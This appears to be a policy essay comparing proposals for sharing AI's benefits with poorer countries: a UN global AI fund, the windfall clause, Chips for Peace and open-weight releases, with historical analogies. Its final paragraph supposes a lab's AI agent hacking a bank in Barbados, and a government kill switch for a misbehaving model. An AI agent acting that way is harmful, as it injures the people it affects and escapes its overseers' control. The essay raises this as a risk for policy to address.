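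Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits. One is development, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI could take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour. Another is self-determination, because a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI is easy to put under pressure. The third is the AI powers' self-interest, since they could use benefits to win support for safety rules, enforce export controls or gain customers. These motives can conflict, because a government that wants allies will prefer to offer access it can withdraw, which should worry a country seeking independence.

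Falling prices may spread some of the benefits without any agreement. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average monthly income in a low-income country. Sending a million tokens (word fragments) to one of Anthropic's models and getting a million back cost $18, about 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. But if the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same work costs about 11 cents two years later. Price is therefore a temporary obstacle for all but the newest models. However, a country whose exports depended on work that AI now does will need money or new industries to replace the lost income, even if everyone there can afford a chatbot.

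The table shows four ways to share more than the market does.

| | Who pays | Who decides | Who receives | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Governments, foundations and companies that volunteer | A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients | Mainly the countries with the least AI capacity | Nothing forces donors to pay, but the fund can withhold money from projects that fail |
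| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Not settled | Humanity broadly | A contract, if someone has the right to sue |
| Chips for Peace | The countries that gain most from AI | Member states | Member states, especially poorer ones | Expulsion, which cuts off chips and models |
| Open-weight release | The developer | The developer, unless its government intervenes | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing, but nobody can recall a copy |

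### A fund at the United Nations

The UN's expert group proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and the Global Digital Compact then asked the secretary-general for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), his response, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would concentrate on the lowest, where electricity is unreliable, data are scarce and private investors see little chance of a return. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would give each country a minimum of computing power, skills, data and models it can adapt, and a strategy for using them.

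According to the secretary-general's report, the initial cost would be $1 billion to $3 billion, and a group of countries should move up a tier within two to four years. The United Nations reported that in February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single tech company's annual revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 billion every 16 days.

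A $3 billion fund split equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable would give each about $33 million. That would buy about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices, with nothing left for electricity or salaries. A health ministry could do a lot with 1,000 chips, but a frontier training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 32 years on them. The fund would therefore add very little to the risk of proliferation. It is also too small to persuade many governments to accept limits they dislike.

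A steering committee would run the fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. Some grants would depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Payment by results works poorly for the poorest countries, which need the money before they can produce results. The secretary-general's report also allows for ordinary grants.

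Getting anyone to contribute is hard. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise Guterres's target of $3 billion, they would need between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The report's model is Unitaid, a health fund that has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is less than the target, and it took almost two decades. Governments such as France's also made the ticket charge compulsory for passengers, whereas the platforms could stop donating whenever profits fell.

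The fund does not exist yet. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that Guterres said in July 2026 that he would soon present recommendations for it. It was still a proposal on 23 November, when he and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors.

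Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This would suit small countries, which couldn't make full use of 1,000 chips, and one region could start without waiting for a global fund.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits they make. Each company would make this promise before it had any prospect of such profits. The share given away would rise as the company's profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its band. The last column assumes that the world produces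 $120 trillion a year, which is roughly right for 2026.

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Annual profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Over 10% | 50% | Over $12 trillion |

A company with a profit of $500 billion would pay 1% of the $380 billion above the first threshold, or $3.8 billion. This is less than 0.8% of its profit but enough to fill the UN's fund. A company with a profit of $3 trillion would pay $10.8 billion on the second band and $360 billion (20% of $1.8 trillion) on the third, for a total of $370.8 billion. This is about 12% of its profit and more than the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024, which was about $212 billion. Divided among the people now in extreme poverty, the company's payment would come to about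 $530 each per year.

Anthropic would pay nothing under the clause today. According to its securities filing of 2 November, it had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the loss was an accounting charge, but the company also lost money on its operations. Even if all the revenue had been profit, a year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, little more than half of the first threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and would owe about $120 million if the clause counted all of a company's profits, not just those from AI.

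The clause is designed for a future in which AI companies take a large part of the world's income, so companies owe nothing under it today and it can't finance what the UN wants to do now. A lab can also postpone its profits, and so its payments, by spending everything it earns on more computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about accounting tricks too, and think careful drafting would prevent only some of them.

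They expected the promise to be cheap when a company signed it. In their example, a company had a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, about 60% more than the most generous American company gave to charity in 2015. They argued that directors could lawfully agree to this because courts judge such a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it.

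That argument gets weaker as labs get closer to success. If a lab now thinks its chance of success is 20% and expects the profits in 16 years instead of 41, the same method gives an expected cost of about $140 billion. Shareholders would be much more likely to sue over a cost that large, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed.

Many people would rather have governments tax AI companies' profits than rely on donations. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, and would let companies donate less if taxes were already high. But they mainly argue that tax revenue would mostly stay in the country that collected it, whereas donations could go anywhere. The record of foreign aid supports them, as Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in 2023.

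The clause would do little to slow the race between labs. In the first section's example, a winner that gave away an eighth of its 10 points would still be 6.75 points ahead of the loser, so labs would still have reason to race. The winner would have to pay its rival to change the rival's incentives, but the clause gives the money to people who were not in the race.

### Access in return for safety rules

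*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement in which member countries would regulate their own frontier labs against catastrophic risks, share the benefits of AI with one another, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from countries that refused to join. The United States and its allies could enforce this exclusion because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar plan in which an international body certifies countries that regulate AI properly, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with those without certification.

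A joint organisation would negotiate the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. Countries that stand to gain most from AI would pay, and poorer members could choose among subsidised AI models, help adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the scheme from the start, because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

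He also recognises that a member could take its share and then leave. It would lose subsidised access to a model on an American server, but might be able to keep any chips or model weights it had received. The benefits that make a country most independent are therefore the most dangerous to give. Sharing technology could also tempt a country close behind the leaders to join the race, so cash is safer.

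A poor country may see an offer to share AI's benefits as a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict technology that the market would have supplied, then ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Under Chips for Peace, a country that can buy the best American models today could lose access to them if it declines to join. Such a condition is easier to defend if the rules are at least as strict for the countries that build AI, which cause most of the risk.

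The name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which he offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States later exported more than 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly as fuel for research reactors. Canada gave India a reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. No inspectors watched the reactor, and the suppliers had no way to get it back.

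The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer but required inspections. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries to help others develop it if they can. It doesn't specify how much help, and countries have not given much. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation has recently aimed to raise around €90 million a year for about 150 countries, or roughly €600,000 each. Almost every country joined the treaty anyway, probably because they mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. An AI agreement might likewise attract members with modest benefits if it made them safer, but recipients would be unwise to accept a promise of help that doesn't specify an amount.

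### Free model weights

A developer can release a model's weights without a committee or treaty, but it must be willing to give away a model it has paid to train. Chinese labs publish many of the best open models, and the Chinese government has made "shared benefits" one of three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. American companies also release open models. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, according to Dennis and colleagues.

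The main advantage of an open model for the recipient is that nobody can take it back. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June, customers everywhere lost access at once, but anyone who had downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it. Local programmers can also adapt an open model to their own needs. This matters because AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, as the UN's scientific panel pointed out in November.

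A free model can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 13 H100 GPUs, which cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices. A university can share or rent such a machine, but most schools and clinics will need someone else to run the model for them. The developer is also not obliged to publish its next model, and China's government could stop exports if it came to regard the weights as strategic, much as the US government did with access to Fable.

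The risks of releasing a model openly are as permanent as the benefits. People who download the model can remove its safeguards and might use it to develop bioweapons. Dennis and colleagues point out that poorer countries might suffer most from such misuse because they have fewer resources to prevent or respond to it. Today's open models may be worth that risk, but later ones will not necessarily be.

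Developers can make sharing AI less dangerous by offering narrower tools, such as ones that diagnose crop diseases, or by running powerful models on their own servers and blocking harmful requests. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build models and distribute them to countries the market underserves. The Collaborative would keep control of the dangerous models, as a company does, but recipients could have a say in when to cut off access.

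### Promises made before the wealth exists

People readily agree to share wealth they don't yet have, but may change their minds once it arrives. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" when many expected a mining boom. An international authority would license the mining and share the proceeds. Companies could choose to pay it 5% of the value of their metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. They would also have to sell their technology, on fair commercial terms, to the authority's own mining company.

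The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994, before any commercial mining had begun, an agreement on carrying out the convention dropped the fixed payments and the compulsory sale of technology. Many industrial countries then joined, but the United States still hasn't. The authority has since signed about 30 exploration contracts, but it has collected no royalties because commercial mining has not begun. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, outside the authority's control.

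The seabed case suggests that a generous agreement achieves little unless the countries that have the technology join, and that those countries can wait for better terms. It also shows some value in agreeing early, because even the weaker version of the agreement recognises that the metals belong to everyone. The industrial countries might never have conceded this once their companies were earning money from the metals.

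OpenAI has already revised a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about 26%. The nonprofit gains sooner under the new arrangement because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach the cap. But if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, the public will get much less than under the original promise.

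Donors can make such promises harder to break by committing money early. Rich countries did this for vaccines by signing legally binding pledges that last 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against the pledges and passes the money on immediately, and the donors repay the bondholders over time. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. The secretary-general's report suggests similar bonds for AI. These would work if governments made the pledges, but few investors would lend against a windfall that may never come. A fund could instead buy shares in AI companies now. Its income would then rise with their profits, and it wouldn't depend on anyone keeping a promise later.

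### When the goods are scarce

Money may not be enough if the countries that have a technology want to keep it. COVAX, which international health organisations set up in 2020 to supply Covid vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Donors had pledged $9.6 billion for poorer countries by June, but COVAX had delivered little more than 900 million doses by December. Rich countries had ordered first and bought more than they needed. India, where COVAX's largest supplier was based, stopped exporting vaccines in the spring to deal with its own epidemic. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

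COVAX eventually supplied nearly two billion doses, but most arrived after the worst of the emergency. A fund for AI could face similar delays during a chip shortage, or if the US government decided that a new model was too valuable or too dangerous to export. The fund would do better to buy computing power in advance and keep some of it in the recipient countries. COVAX didn't have that option because the vaccines didn't yet exist.

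The World Health Organization's framework for pandemic influenza gives recipients more to bargain with. Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples around the end of 2006, after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members adopted the framework in 2011, after four years of negotiation. Companies that use the WHO's influenza laboratories pay a total of $28 million a year. Vaccine makers that want virus samples also sign contracts to reserve part of their output in a pandemic, and these contracts now cover about a tenth of expected production.

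The promise of reserved doses is untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, and exporting governments might block the doses as India did. But companies have made the annual payments because they need the samples and laboratories. Few countries without a frontier lab have anything as hard to replace as samples of a new virus. Some control things the AI powers want, such as minerals, sites for data centres, or customs posts on the route that smuggled chips take to China. Those countries could ask for computing power or money in return, and would get better terms by negotiating together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

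Countries that buy AI could also bargain for protection against it. In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". A switch would help against a model that misbehaved, but not if the supplier cut the country off or the country relied on the model too much to use the switch. In those cases, Barbados would need a second supplier, or an open model that it had already downloaded and knew how to run.
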